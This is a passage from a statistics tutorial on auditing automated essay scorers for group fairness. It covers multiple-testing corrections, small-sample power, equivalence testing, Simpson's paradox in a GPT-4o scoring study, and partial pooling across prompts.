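Besides prompts, *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) lists groups, metrics, decision thresholds and versions of the model as reasons that the number of tests grows. An auditor who applies three metrics to five ways of grouping students on twelve prompts runs 180 tests of one scorer. If the scorer is fair, the auditor should expect about nine false alarms at the 5% significance level.

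A mix of passes and failures is also easy to misread. Suppose the gap between two groups is 0.10 points on one prompt (p = 0.03) and 0.08 points on another (p = 0.09). The scorer fails on the first prompt and passes on the second, but the gaps differ by only 0.02 points, which is well within chance. To claim that the scorer behaves differently on the two prompts, the auditor has to test the difference between the gaps.

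### Which tests belong together

A correction for multiple testing applies to a "family" of tests, and the auditor has to decide which tests belong to it. Researchers at the US government's Institute of Education Sciences face the same problem when they test a teaching programme on many outcomes. Schochet, who wrote the institute's guidelines on the problem, recommends dividing the tests into two sets before analysing any data. Confirmatory tests address the study's central questions, and the researcher corrects them for multiple testing. Researchers use exploratory tests to look for leads. These tests need no correction, but their results are preliminary until another study confirms them.

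Whether confirmatory tests need correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. If an auditor tests a scorer on twelve prompts and claims that it is biased on at least one, the tests need correction, because a false positive on any one prompt would be enough to support the claim. No correction is needed to claim that the scorer is biased on every prompt, because all twelve tests would have to be significant.

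For an essay scorer, a sensible confirmatory family might be the tests of one measure for one pair of groups on all the prompts in use. If the programme would withdraw the scorer because of a gap in any of three pairs of groups, the tests for all three pairs belong in the family. Tests of a competing scorer usually don't belong in it, since they address a different question.

### Correcting twelve p-values

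Suppose an audit of one scorer on twelve prompts gives these p-values, in ascending order: 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.041, 0.09, 0.20, 0.35, 0.48, 0.66 and 0.83. Without correction, six are significant at the 5% level. The table shows the thresholds that three corrections set for the seven smallest p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
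| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, here 0.05/12 = 0.0042. Two prompts remain significant. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

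Holm's method controls the same error rate but loosens the threshold at each step. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12. If it passes, the auditor compares the next smallest with 0.05/11, the one after that with 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.001 and 0.004 pass, but 0.012 is above 0.005, so Holm also keeps two prompts. It never keeps fewer than Bonferroni. An appendix to the Institute of Education Sciences guidelines notes a drawback: Holm's method can't produce adjusted confidence intervals, while Bonferroni can.

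The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each one's threshold at 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Here that is the third p-value, 0.012, which is below its threshold of 0.0125, so three prompts remain significant.

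A p-value can count as significant under this method even if it is above its own threshold. If the third and fourth p-values had been 0.014 and 0.016, the fourth would have met its threshold of 0.0167, so the third would have counted as significant too. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same steps to decide which groups of people to flag when an auditor tests many at once. The speech audit by Kwako and colleagues also used thresholds of this kind.

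The 5% is an average over many audits, so it doesn't mean that each of the three flagged prompts has a 5% chance of being a false alarm. An audit can also use a different target, such as Wang's example of 10%, which doubles every threshold in the last column. The sixth p-value, 0.041, is then below its threshold of 0.05, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all six prompts that were significant before correction.

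*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of how to audit language models, compared these methods on datasets in which the researchers had planted gaps, so they knew which flags were correct. It reports that Holm flagged almost the same gaps as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted gaps, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct.

The choice of tests to include in the family can change which results are significant. With a thirteenth prompt on which the scorer was plainly fair, Bonferroni's threshold would fall to 0.0038, and the prompt with a p-value of 0.004 would no longer be significant. It would still be significant under Holm, but not if the auditor added a fourteenth such prompt. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, adding tests can also make more prompts significant. If the auditor added ten tests of a very biased second scorer, all with p-values below 0.001, five of the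 original twelve prompts would be significant instead of three. A developer could therefore hide a gap by adding tests that the scorer is sure to pass, and a critic could make a gap appear significant by adding tests that are sure to fail. An auditor can prevent both by publishing the list of tests before scoring any essays.

### Tests that share essays

Tests of one scorer on different prompts use different essays, so they may be nearly independent. Tests of several scorers on the same prompt are not independent, because they all use the same human ratings. If the economically disadvantaged students who answered a prompt happened to get unusually harsh ratings, every scorer would appear to over-score them. Results on OSD, OSA and CSD are also related, because all three measures are calculated from the same scoring errors.

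Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when tests overlap, but they correct more than necessary. Benjamini-Hochberg is reliable for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence. According to the Institute of Education Sciences appendix, researchers don't yet know how well it performs outside those conditions.

An auditor with a computer can measure the dependence directly:

1. Keep each essay's human score and all its system scores together, and shuffle the group labels among the essays on each prompt.
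2. Run every test on the shuffled data and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. For each real p-value, calculate the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as small. That share is the corrected p-value.

Shuffling the group labels removes any real connection between group and error but leaves the connections between tests intact. For a same-score comparison, the auditor should shuffle labels only among essays with the same human score. If students wrote more than one essay each, the auditor should shuffle labels by student, so that all of a student's essays get the same label.

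*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) shows how much such a correction can remove. It applied tests of differential item functioning to 398 questions from a safety benchmark for language models, comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. With a 5% cut-off for each question, the tests flagged 94, against about 20 expected by chance. Thirteen remained after a family-wise correction based on simulated data. In a comparison of open models with closed ones, the correction reduced the count from 41 to zero. The data could not establish any one of those 41 at the stricter standard, but some may still be real, since 41 is about twice the number expected by chance.

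### Nine scorers on twelve prompts

A study by Yang and colleagues from early 2024 is the largest published example of repeated fairness tests in essay scoring. Its scorers are older than today's language models, so it is now useful mainly for its method and tables of results. The researchers used a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. After removing essays without demographic details, they had 20,626 essays on twelve prompts, with 1,368 to 2,157 per prompt.

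Five of the nine scorers were prompt-specific, which means they were trained on human-scored essays from the same prompt they later scored. To avoid testing a scorer on its own training essays, the researchers divided each prompt's essays into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until they had tested all five. The other four scorers were cross-prompt, which means they were trained on essays from the other eleven prompts. This is cheaper for a school because nobody has to mark essays on the new topic first. Prompt-specific scorers were more accurate. The best, a shortened version of BERT, had an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the best cross-prompt scorer.

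Yang and colleagues calculated OSA, OSD and CSD for each scorer on each prompt, which makes 9 × 12 × 3 = 324 tests for each way of dividing the students. They counted a result as bias if it was significant at the 5% level, and they mention no correction for multiple testing. Chance alone would produce about 16 significant results. The tests for economic status produced 50, including 22 for one scorer, SKIPFLOW-LSTM.

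| Students divided by | Alarms, all nine scorers | Alarms, SKIPFLOW-LSTM | Alarms, other eight scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic status | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| English language learner status | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| Race (White or not) | 23 | 12 | 11 |
| Disability | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Gender | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| *Expected by chance* | *16* | *2* | *14* |

Yang and colleagues concluded that economic status was the main source of bias and that gender mattered least. The counts for economic status are hard to attribute to chance, even without SKIPFLOW-LSTM. But for race, disability and gender, the other eight scorers together had fewer alarms than perfectly fair scorers would have on average. Across all five divisions, they had 79 alarms in 1,440 tests, compared with the 72 expected by chance.

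The order of the rows also reflects group size. Economic status split the students fairly evenly on every prompt, but English language learners wrote 7% or less of the essays on nine of the twelve prompts. They wrote more than a fifth of the essays on the other three, which accounted for 25 of the 37 alarms for English language learner status.

The 16 expected alarms are an average, and the actual number would vary from study to study. How much it would vary depends on how often the nine scorers pass or fail together, since they all marked the same essays. If the 324 tests were independent, the standard deviation would be about 4, and 50 alarms would be almost impossible by chance. If the scorers always passed or failed together, it would be about 12, and 50 alarms would be unlikely. The alarms do cluster on certain prompts. Three accurate neural scorers had ten CSD alarms for economic status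 between them, and eight of those were on just three prompts. Something about those essays, or their human scores, probably affected all three scorers.

The published figures also suggest that the tests were stricter, or used fewer essays, than the paper's description implies. With 1,600 essays on a prompt, a group difference that explains about 0.2% of the variance is significant at the 5% level. Yet the smallest OSA or OSD marked as significant in any of the five divisions is 1.1%. Significant values between 0.2% and 1.1% should have been common. Either testing only a fifth of a prompt's essays at a time or using a stricter rule for declaring bias would explain their absence. Under a stricter rule, chance would produce fewer than 16 alarms, so the 50 would be stronger evidence. With either explanation, some real gaps of less than 1% could be among the results marked "not significant".

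The tables don't list p-values, so readers can't apply the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, but they can count each scorer's alarms on each measure. Nine scorers and three measures make 27 counts, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/27, or 0.19%. With twelve independent prompts, a fair scorer has a 0.22% chance of four or more alarms on one measure, which is just above the threshold, and a 0.02% chance of five or more, which is well below it.

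A small discrepancy in the paper therefore matters. For TDNN, a cross-prompt neural network, the table of results by prompt shows five OSD alarms and one CSD alarm for economic status, but the summary table lists four and two. TDNN's OSD result holds after the correction if the count is five, but not if it is four. SKIPFLOW-LSTM's ten OSA alarms and ten OSD alarms hold either way.

### One scorer behind a general finding

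Yang and colleagues also concluded that prompt-specific scorers were more often biased by economic status than cross-prompt scorers. The table below gives the average number of prompts with an alarm for each kind of scorer.

| Measure | All five prompt-specific scorers | Prompt-specific without SKIPFLOW-LSTM | Four cross-prompt scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSA | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OSD | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
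| CSD | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

On OSA and OSD, the finding depends entirely on SKIPFLOW-LSTM and reverses without it. On CSD it holds with or without that scorer.

SKIPFLOW-LSTM's results are too consistent to be chance, but they are strange. On the first prompt, its average error was 0.53 points overall, and its half-point gap means it was off by about 0.83 points for disadvantaged students and 0.31 for the rest. No other scorer had a gap of more than 0.10 points, in either direction, on the same essays. SKIPFLOW-LSTM's OSA and OSD were also nearly equal on all ten prompts where they were significant, for example 0.111 and 0.112 on the first. OSA measures the size of errors and OSD measures their direction, so the two would normally differ. They could coincide if nearly all the errors were in the same direction, or if there was a mistake in the file of scores. An auditor who saw this pattern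 should check the file before looking for causes in the model.

The remaining difference between the two kinds of scorer looks like the conflict between overall and same-score tests. TDNN had OSD alarms on five prompts, and on three of them its agreement with the human raters was very poor (kappa of 0.09, 0.23 and 0.11), so its overall gaps may come from the pull toward the mean. CNN-LSTM-ATT, an accurate prompt-specific network, had the opposite pattern for economic status, with no OSA or OSD alarms and four CSD alarms. On those four prompts, economic status explained 0.7% to 2.0% of the variance in its errors once the human score was held fixed. Such gaps could come from noise in the human ratings or from a scorer that pulls scores toward the average of the writer's group.

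Yang and colleagues nevertheless recommended CNN-LSTM-ATT as the fairest prompt-specific scorer because its average MAED was only 0.004 points. An auditor using the CSD instead would have ranked it last of the nine scorers, because no other scorer had more CSD alarms.

### Gaps that cancel between prompts

Another weakness of the average MAED is that gaps in opposite directions cancel. In TDNN's results for economic status below, a positive figure means that TDNN's errors were larger for students who weren't disadvantaged.

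| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAED | +0.099 | +0.057 | +0.036 | +0.033 | +0.041 | +0.012 | −0.221 | −0.149 | −0.133 | +0.015 | +0.102 | +0.001 |

TDNN's average is −0.009, which looks like equal accuracy. If the auditor drops the signs before averaging, the result is 0.075, about eight times as far from zero. TDNN ranks fifth of the nine scorers on the signed average and eighth on the unsigned one. Only SKIPFLOW-LSTM has a larger unsigned average, 0.312. Its signed average is the same because its errors were larger for disadvantaged students on every prompt.

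The signed average shows whether the scorer is less accurate for one group over the whole set of prompts, but a student usually answers only one or two of them. A disadvantaged student who wrote on prompt 7 gets no benefit from TDNN's smaller errors for disadvantaged students on prompt 1. If a state uses one prompt each year, all of a year's students may be scored on the prompt with the largest gap.

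Unsigned averages can also mislead, because random variation makes them positive even for a perfectly fair scorer. If errors follow a bell curve, a fair scorer as accurate as CNN-LSTM-ATT would have an unsigned average of about 0.013. CNN-LSTM-ATT's actual average was 0.018, so its gaps were hardly larger than chance would produce. For TDNN, the average expected by chance is about 0.020, roughly a quarter of its actual average.

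A single test can cover all the prompts without letting gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The auditor divides each gap by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. With twelve prompts and no real gaps, the total should be about 12, and a total above 21 is significant at the 5% level. TDNN's total is roughly 190, while a test of its signed average gives a p-value of about 0.2. Schochet suggests testing one combined outcome to avoid many separate tests. That works well if all the prompts are likely to show a gap in the same direction, but the sum of squares is safer when the directions may differ.

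### Stable accuracy and unequal essay types

Some studies use a single test to compare accuracy between prompts. Gayed did this for the tuned Gemma 3 scorer on the eight TOEFL prompts. The scorer's agreement with the human bands ranged from 76.8% to 80.5%, and the differences between prompts were not significant (p = 0.29). Agreement was no higher on prompts similar to the training topics.

The overall percentages were nearly the same on the two prompts because differences within the bands offset each other. On a prompt about broad knowledge and specialisation, the scorer placed 78.6% of high-band essays correctly, compared with 63.4% on the other prompt. In the medium band it did worse on the first prompt, with 81.6% correct compared with 89.5%. The scorer seems to have been more generous on the first prompt, which made it more accurate on strong essays and less accurate on middling ones.

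The gap between first languages could also have differed across prompts even though accuracy was stable. Comparing ten languages with a reference language on each of eight prompts would take 80 tests. Gayed instead combined the prompts to measure the gap, which gives a more precise average but doesn't show which prompts had the largest gap.

*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) tests whether open language models, whose weights anyone can download, score essays as well and as fairly as closed ones such as GPT-4. Its fairness analysis used 2,466 essays from a Cambridge exam for learners of English. Eight models each received the scoring rubric and three essays with human scores as examples. The researchers compared the models' average errors for writers aged up to 25 and older writers, and for Asian and non-Asian writers. They also looked at these gaps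 by type of essay.

On three of the five essay types, including arguments and letters, scoring errors were almost the same across groups. On commentaries and suggestions, some models had gaps of up to 5%. Open and closed models showed similar patterns. Oketch and colleagues describe the gaps as relatively mild. They had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so if the 5% refers to that scale, it equals two marks on a test marked out of 40.

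Gaps in two of the five essay types may be a real pattern or a result of making many comparisons. Five types and two ways of dividing the writers give ten comparisons for each model, or 80 for all eight. The paper presents the gaps as charts of average error, so a reader can't tell which would remain after correcting for the number of comparisons. Similar gaps in several models are weaker evidence than they seem, because all eight scored the same essays. Suggestions are also rare in the collection, appearing in only two of its six sets of tasks. Those two sets have 377 essays in total, including other types.

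The statistical model that Oketch and colleagues used contains a better test, an interaction term for group and essay type, which checks in one step whether the gap differs between types. If that term is significant, it makes sense to look at each type separately. If it isn't, the commentaries and suggestions may stand out only because some types had to have the largest gaps.

### What a correction costs students

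Every correction that prevents false alarms also causes tests to miss some real gaps. Schochet simulated this with 1,000 people in each of two groups and a true difference of an eighth of a standard deviation. A single test detected the difference 80% of the time. With Bonferroni's correction, the detection rate fell to 59% for five tests, 41% for 20 and 31% for 50. The same calculation gives 47% for twelve tests, so an audit of twelve prompts using this correction would miss more than half of the gaps of that size. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction missed fewer real differences, detecting 55% of them when a fifth of the tests had one and 74% when four-fifths did.

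Researchers disagree about whether these losses are worth accepting. Schochet cites statisticians who would rather leave p-values uncorrected and rely on common sense and other evidence to catch errors. Others reply that uncorrected tests let researchers pick out and publish chance results. In a fairness audit, the two kinds of error also affect different people. A false alarm takes up the developer's time and may lead to a change that makes the scorer less accurate. A missed gap leaves students with wrong scores that they are unlikely ever to discover.

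Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose separate tests for certification and screening. An auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap. A certification test flags a gap as over the tolerance only on strong evidence, while a screening test gives early warnings at the risk of more mistakes. One of their simulations divided about 1,000 observations among 26 groups, half of which exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation. With the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the certification test detected 19% of the groups that exceeded the tolerance, and 4% of its flags were false on average. The more sensitive of their two screening tests detected 58%, with 16% of its flags false.

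That sensitivity also produces many false alarms. In simulations where every group's gap was exactly at the tolerance, the screening test flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the certification test. Even when there were no gaps, the screening test raised an alarm in 30% of audits. Tang and colleagues therefore say that nobody should treat a screening alert as proof of a violation.

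Auditors can combine the two purposes by testing twice. Suppose an auditor flags every prompt with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, collects as many new essays for each flagged prompt as in the first round, and requires a p-value below 0.05 on those too. A fair prompt has a 0.25% chance of failing both tests, so twelve fair prompts have about a 3% chance of producing any false alarm. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, both detect it 64% of the time, compared with 47% for a single test with Bonferroni's correction. Doubling the number of essays on all twelve prompts and then applying Bonferroni's correction would detect the gap 86% of the time, but human raters would have to score far more essays.

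In the example with twelve p-values, the auditor would collect new essays on six prompts, including the three that every correction rejected at the 5% level. While the auditor collects and scores them, students may be receiving scores on those prompts. Wang suggests that auditors who can't rule out a harmful gap consider a precautionary response while they gather evidence. For an essay test, human raters could score essays on the six prompts until the new results arrive.

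## Small groups and pooled results

A prompt may pass a fairness test and still have a large gap if too few students from one group answered it. Suppose 26 non-native speakers of English answer a prompt, and their scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The standard error of their mean error, which measures how much the mean would vary from one sample to another, is 0.9/√26, or about 0.18 points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far, roughly 0.35 points, on either side of the mean. If the group's sample mean error is exactly zero, the test result would be "not significant", but the true mean error could still be a third of a point in either direction.

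### What a small sample can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size. If 849 native speakers answer the same prompt as the 26 non-native speakers, a test at the 5% level has a 20% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 points. Power reaches 80%, the level researchers usually aim for, when the gap is half a point. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for a test to reject the hypothesis that the model is fair.

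Low power also distorts the estimated gaps that reach significance. With these numbers, an estimate has to be at least 0.35 points to be significant. If the true gap is 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by at least 75%.

Doubling the number of essays from native speakers to 1,698 leaves the interval for the gap at about 0.35 points either way, while doubling the number from non-native speakers to 52 narrows it to 0.25. Detecting a 0.2-point gap 80% of the time would take about 195 non-native speakers. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) shows how to plan group sizes for models with yes-or-no outputs, including groups of unequal size.

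Auditors sometimes merge small groups to get a larger sample, but this can hide gaps in opposite directions. In the ETS speech data, merging German and Japanese speakers would have combined a group that received higher machine scores than others with the same human scores and a group that received lower ones.

Comparing two groups' separate confidence intervals by eye is also unreliable, as Wang warns. Suppose two groups' mean errors differ by 0.3 points and each has a standard error of 0.1. The 95% intervals overlap, yet the difference is significant (p = 0.03) because its standard error is only 0.14. The auditor should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

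### Showing that a gap is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap and looks for evidence against that assumption, so a scorer can pass because the audit was too small. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor states the largest acceptable gap, δ, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other. The scorer passes only if the data reject both possibilities:

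- the gap is −δ or lower
- the gap is +δ or higher

The usual procedure, which Schuirmann published in 1987, tests each possibility separately at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.

Suppose the limit is 0.25 points. With 26 non-native and 849 native speakers, the 90% interval extends 0.29 points either way, so the scorer can't pass even if the estimated gap is zero. A fair scorer would need about 128 non-native speakers to have an 80% chance of passing.

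A large sample can give the opposite result. With 374 non-native and 1,124 native speakers, an estimated gap of 0.15 points has a 90% interval from 0.06 to 0.24. The gap is statistically significant, but the scorer passes because the whole interval is below the limit. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence testing because an ordinary test will flag even a trivial gap if the dataset is large enough.

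How strict the method is depends on the limit, and a developer could get almost any scorer to pass by choosing a generous limit after seeing the results. Pricing audits can use a regulator's tolerance as the limit. Essay scoring has no agreed limit in points, and a strict limit requires a lot of data. With a limit of 0.1 points, a fair scorer would need about 700 students in the smaller group to have an 80% chance of passing, however large the other group was.

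An audit can find that the gap is within the limit, that it exceeds the limit, or that the data are inconclusive, so failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that a scorer is unfair. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), which covers a system for approving medical treatment, uses ordinary tests only for screening and bases its main assessment on intervals and a tolerance band. Cherian and Candès (2023) extend the idea to many groups. They repeatedly resample the data to bound all the gaps together, then flag groups for which the model performs badly and certify those for which it performs adequately.

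### GPT-4o on six prompts

The group sizes in these examples come from *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether GPT-4o's scoring bias is related to its ability to recognise a writer's background. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but the study's way of combining prompts is still common.

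The researchers used the same collection of school essays as in their test of nine scorers. Humans had scored each essay from 1 to 6. The researchers kept the essays for six prompts that didn't require students to read a source text. They tested GPT-4o on 60% of these essays (5,592) and set aside the other 40% as a pool for choosing three examples to include in the instructions. Testing on most of that pool too would have raised the smallest group from 26 students to about 43.

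In three separate tasks, GPT-4o guessed each writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay using a rubric and example essays with scores of 1, 3 and 6. It could answer "uncertain" for either guess. The researchers ran each task five times with reworded instructions, then took the majority guess and the average score.

GPT-4o predicted the writer's gender for only 4% to 13% of essays, depending on the prompt, but predicted language background for at least 97%. Its language predictions were correct 75% to 87% of the time. On five of the six prompts, always answering "native" would have been correct more often. On the prompt about summer projects, for example, 97% of the writers were native speakers and GPT-4o's accuracy was 87%, so it must have labeled at least 89 native speakers as non-native.

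Yang and colleagues then divided the essays by whether GPT-4o had guessed the writer's background correctly, counting "uncertain" as a failure. They calculated OSA, OSD, CSD and MAED in each subset, for each prompt and for all six together. A regression on language background, the correctness of the guess and the interaction between them gives the average error for each combination. The table shows the results. A positive gap means a higher average error for non-native speakers.

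| Prompt | Native / non-native writers | Native, correct guess | Non-native, correct guess | Gap, correct guess | Gap, no correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 849 / 26 | +0.57 | +0.36 | −0.21 | −0.55 |
| Mandatory activities | 779 / 60 | +0.31 | +0.12 | −0.19 | +0.30 |
| Phones at school | 781 / 32 | +0.10 | +0.47 | +0.37 | −0.29 |
| Grades for activities | 770 / 37 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
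| Community service | 728 / 32 | −0.19 | +0.04 | +0.23 | −0.39 |
| Distance learning | 1,124 / 374 | +0.69 | +0.93 | +0.24 | −0.48 |
| *All six pooled* | *5,031 / 561* | *+0.29* | *+0.71* | *+0.42* | *−0.08* |

Some averages are negative, so the regression must have used signed errors. The paper doesn't say whether it subtracted H from S or S from H, so a positive figure could mean over-scoring or under-scoring. It interprets positive coefficients as larger errors, but that doesn't follow when the errors are signed.

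Yang and colleagues concluded from the pooled results that scoring bias was more pronounced when GPT-4o recognised a writer's language background. The pooled MAED is consistent with this conclusion. Non-native speakers' errors were 0.21 points larger than native speakers' when GPT-4o guessed the writer's background correctly, and 0.04 points smaller when it guessed incorrectly.

Gender made little difference in the pooled results, and most of the fairness tests on it were not significant. But the groups were sometimes very small. On the prompt about phones, GPT-4o correctly guessed the gender of only about 30 students. Among them, boys' errors were 0.54 points larger than girls' on average, yet the OSA, OSD and CSD tests were all not significant.

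### How the mix of prompts creates a gap

The pooled gap of 0.42 points for correct guesses is larger than the gap on any of the six prompts. If native and non-native speakers had answered each prompt in the same proportions, the pooled gap would be an average of the six gaps and could not exceed the largest.

But about 67% of non-native speakers answered the prompt on distance learning, compared with 22% of native speakers. GPT-4o's average error was also highest on that prompt for both groups.

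To see how much this matters, suppose GPT-4o had treated the two groups identically, so that non-native speakers had the same average error as native speakers on every prompt. Using the native speakers' averages for correct guesses, the pooled results would be:

- native speakers, with 22% of essays on distance learning: +0.29
- non-native speakers, with 67% on distance learning: +0.51

The pooled gap would be 0.22 points even with no gap on any prompt. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups of data creates or reverses a pattern. The mix of prompts alone could therefore account for about half of the published gap.

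The mix of prompts also affects the comparison between correct guesses and the rest. On five of the six prompts, the gap between native and non-native speakers was larger in absolute size when GPT-4o had not guessed correctly. The pooled figures show the opposite because the mix of prompts pushed both gaps upward, which increased the positive gap for correct guesses and cancelled most of the negative gap for the rest. The MAED has the same reversal on distance learning, where the difference in error size was 0.17 points for correct guesses and 0.25 for the rest.

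The researchers gave more weight to essays from under-represented groups, but their description of the weights doesn't mention the prompt. Weighting by group size can't correct the mix of prompts within a group. If every non-native speaker's essay counted nine times, the group would have as much weight as the native speakers, but 67% of that weight would still be on distance learning. The published averages suggest that the researchers left the mix unchanged. For correct guesses, native speakers' pooled average is 0.294, close to the 0.291 obtained by weighting their result on each prompt by the number of native speakers who wrote on it.

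Weighting essays by both group and prompt could correct the mix. To match the native speakers' mix, a non-native speaker's essay on distance learning would count about a third as much as usual, and one on summer projects about 3.6 times as much. But the result would then depend heavily on 26 students.

### What the split by correct guesses compares

The mix of prompts doesn't fully explain the results. Within most prompts, the gap was still higher when GPT-4o guessed correctly than when it didn't, by about 0.7 points on the distance learning prompt.

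The mix of students in each half may explain part of this. GPT-4o probably guessed language background correctly for native speakers who wrote fluently and for non-native speakers who made more mistakes in English. If so, the comparison for correct guesses is between relatively strong native writers and relatively weak non-native writers, while the comparison for incorrect guesses is between weaker native writers and stronger non-native writers. A scorer whose errors depend on essay quality would then produce gaps in opposite directions, even if language background had no effect on its scores.

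Comparing essays with the same human score tests this explanation. On the distance learning prompt, language background still explained 9.3% of the variance in signed error for correct guesses and 5.1% for the others, so essay quality, at least as the raters judged it, doesn't account for the whole effect. Noise in the human scores may still contribute. On the prompts about mandatory activities and grades, the same test found no significant difference for either set of guesses.

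A comparison within prompts would show whether scoring errors differed between non-native and native speakers who answered the same question. Controlling for the human score as well would show whether the difference remained between essays that raters considered equally good. Neither comparison could show that GPT-4o caused the difference by recognising a writer's background. It guessed backgrounds and scored essays in separate sessions, and the features that reveal a writer's background may also affect the score directly.

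### A separate intercept for each prompt

The simplest way to remove the effect of the mix is to give each prompt its own intercept in the regression:

S − H = a(prompt) + b(group) + remainder

The intercept a(prompt) accounts for any tendency to score everyone too high or too low on that prompt, so the estimate b comes only from comparisons between students who answered the same prompt. To compare students with the same human score, the auditor adds that score as another set of categories.

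The GPT-4o study's published coefficients and standard errors allow a rough calculation of the gap with separate intercepts. For essays where GPT-4o correctly guessed the writer's background, the gap falls from 0.42 points to about 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.27. For the other essays, it changes from −0.08 to about −0.26. This is evidence of a gap within prompts in both groups, and the gap is larger in size where GPT-4o failed to recognise the writer's background.

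This regression still assumes the gap is the same on every prompt. It gives more weight to prompts with more data, so the distance learning prompt supplies about 63% of the estimate for correct guesses. If the gap varies, the result mostly describes that prompt. An auditor could instead estimate a separate gap for each prompt by adding an interaction between group and prompt, but the estimate for summer projects would again depend on 26 non-native speakers, or fewer after the split by correct guesses.

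### Partial pooling

A mixed model is a compromise between one gap for all prompts and a separate gap for each. It assumes that the true gaps vary around an average, usually following a bell curve, and estimates both the average and the spread. It then draws each prompt's gap toward the average:

estimated gap = w × observed gap + (1 − w) × average gap

w = variance of true gaps / (variance of true gaps + squared standard error)

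Under partial pooling, the estimate for a prompt with many students hardly moves, because its standard error is small and w is close to 1. With few students, w is lower and the estimate moves further. Partial pooling of gaps requires a model in which the group effect varies by prompt. In the simplest mixed model in Wang's primer, only the intercept varies, so the model estimates a single gap for all prompts.

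For correct guesses, the six observed gaps vary somewhat more than expected from their standard errors. The excess implies that the true gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. The table shows the partially pooled estimates and the estimated chance that each prompt's true gap exceeds 0.25 points in either direction.

| Prompt | Observed gap | Standard error | Gap after partial pooling | Chance that the gap exceeds 0.25 |
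|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | −0.21 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 6% |
| Mandatory activities | −0.19 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 4% |
| Phones at school | +0.37 | 0.23 | +0.19 | 32% |
| Grades for activities | −0.03 | 0.24 | +0.06 | 8% |
| Community service | +0.23 | 0.19 | +0.15 | 21% |
| Distance learning | +0.24 | 0.07 | +0.22 | 31% |

The weight w is 0.84 for distance learning but 0.32 for summer projects, so the gap of −0.21 on summer projects disappears. The average gap is about 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.29. It is lower than the 0.16 from the regression with separate intercepts because distance learning has about 31% of the weight in the average instead of 63%.

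The average gap of 0.16 describes the students in this study, and most of the non-native speakers among them wrote about distance learning. The average of 0.09 estimates the gap on a typical prompt, which a school would want to know before using the scorer on a new one. Its interval includes zero, so the study can't show that GPT-4o would have a gap in either direction on a new prompt.

Six prompts are very few for estimating how much gaps vary. The test of whether these six differ gives p = 0.08, so the true spread could be zero or well above 0.16. If it were zero, every pooled estimate would equal the average. The percentages in the table treat 0.16 as known, so they appear more precise than they are.

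### Empirical Bayes and the cost of a mistake

Calculations like these are examples of empirical Bayes methods. *Reasonable uncertainty* (2025), a study of methods for detecting discrimination, lists three ingredients: data from several related units (here the prompts), a distribution of the true values across those units, and the quantity that someone who knew that distribution would calculate for each unit, such as the chance that its gap exceeds the limit. In practice the analyst doesn't know the distribution and estimates it from the same data.

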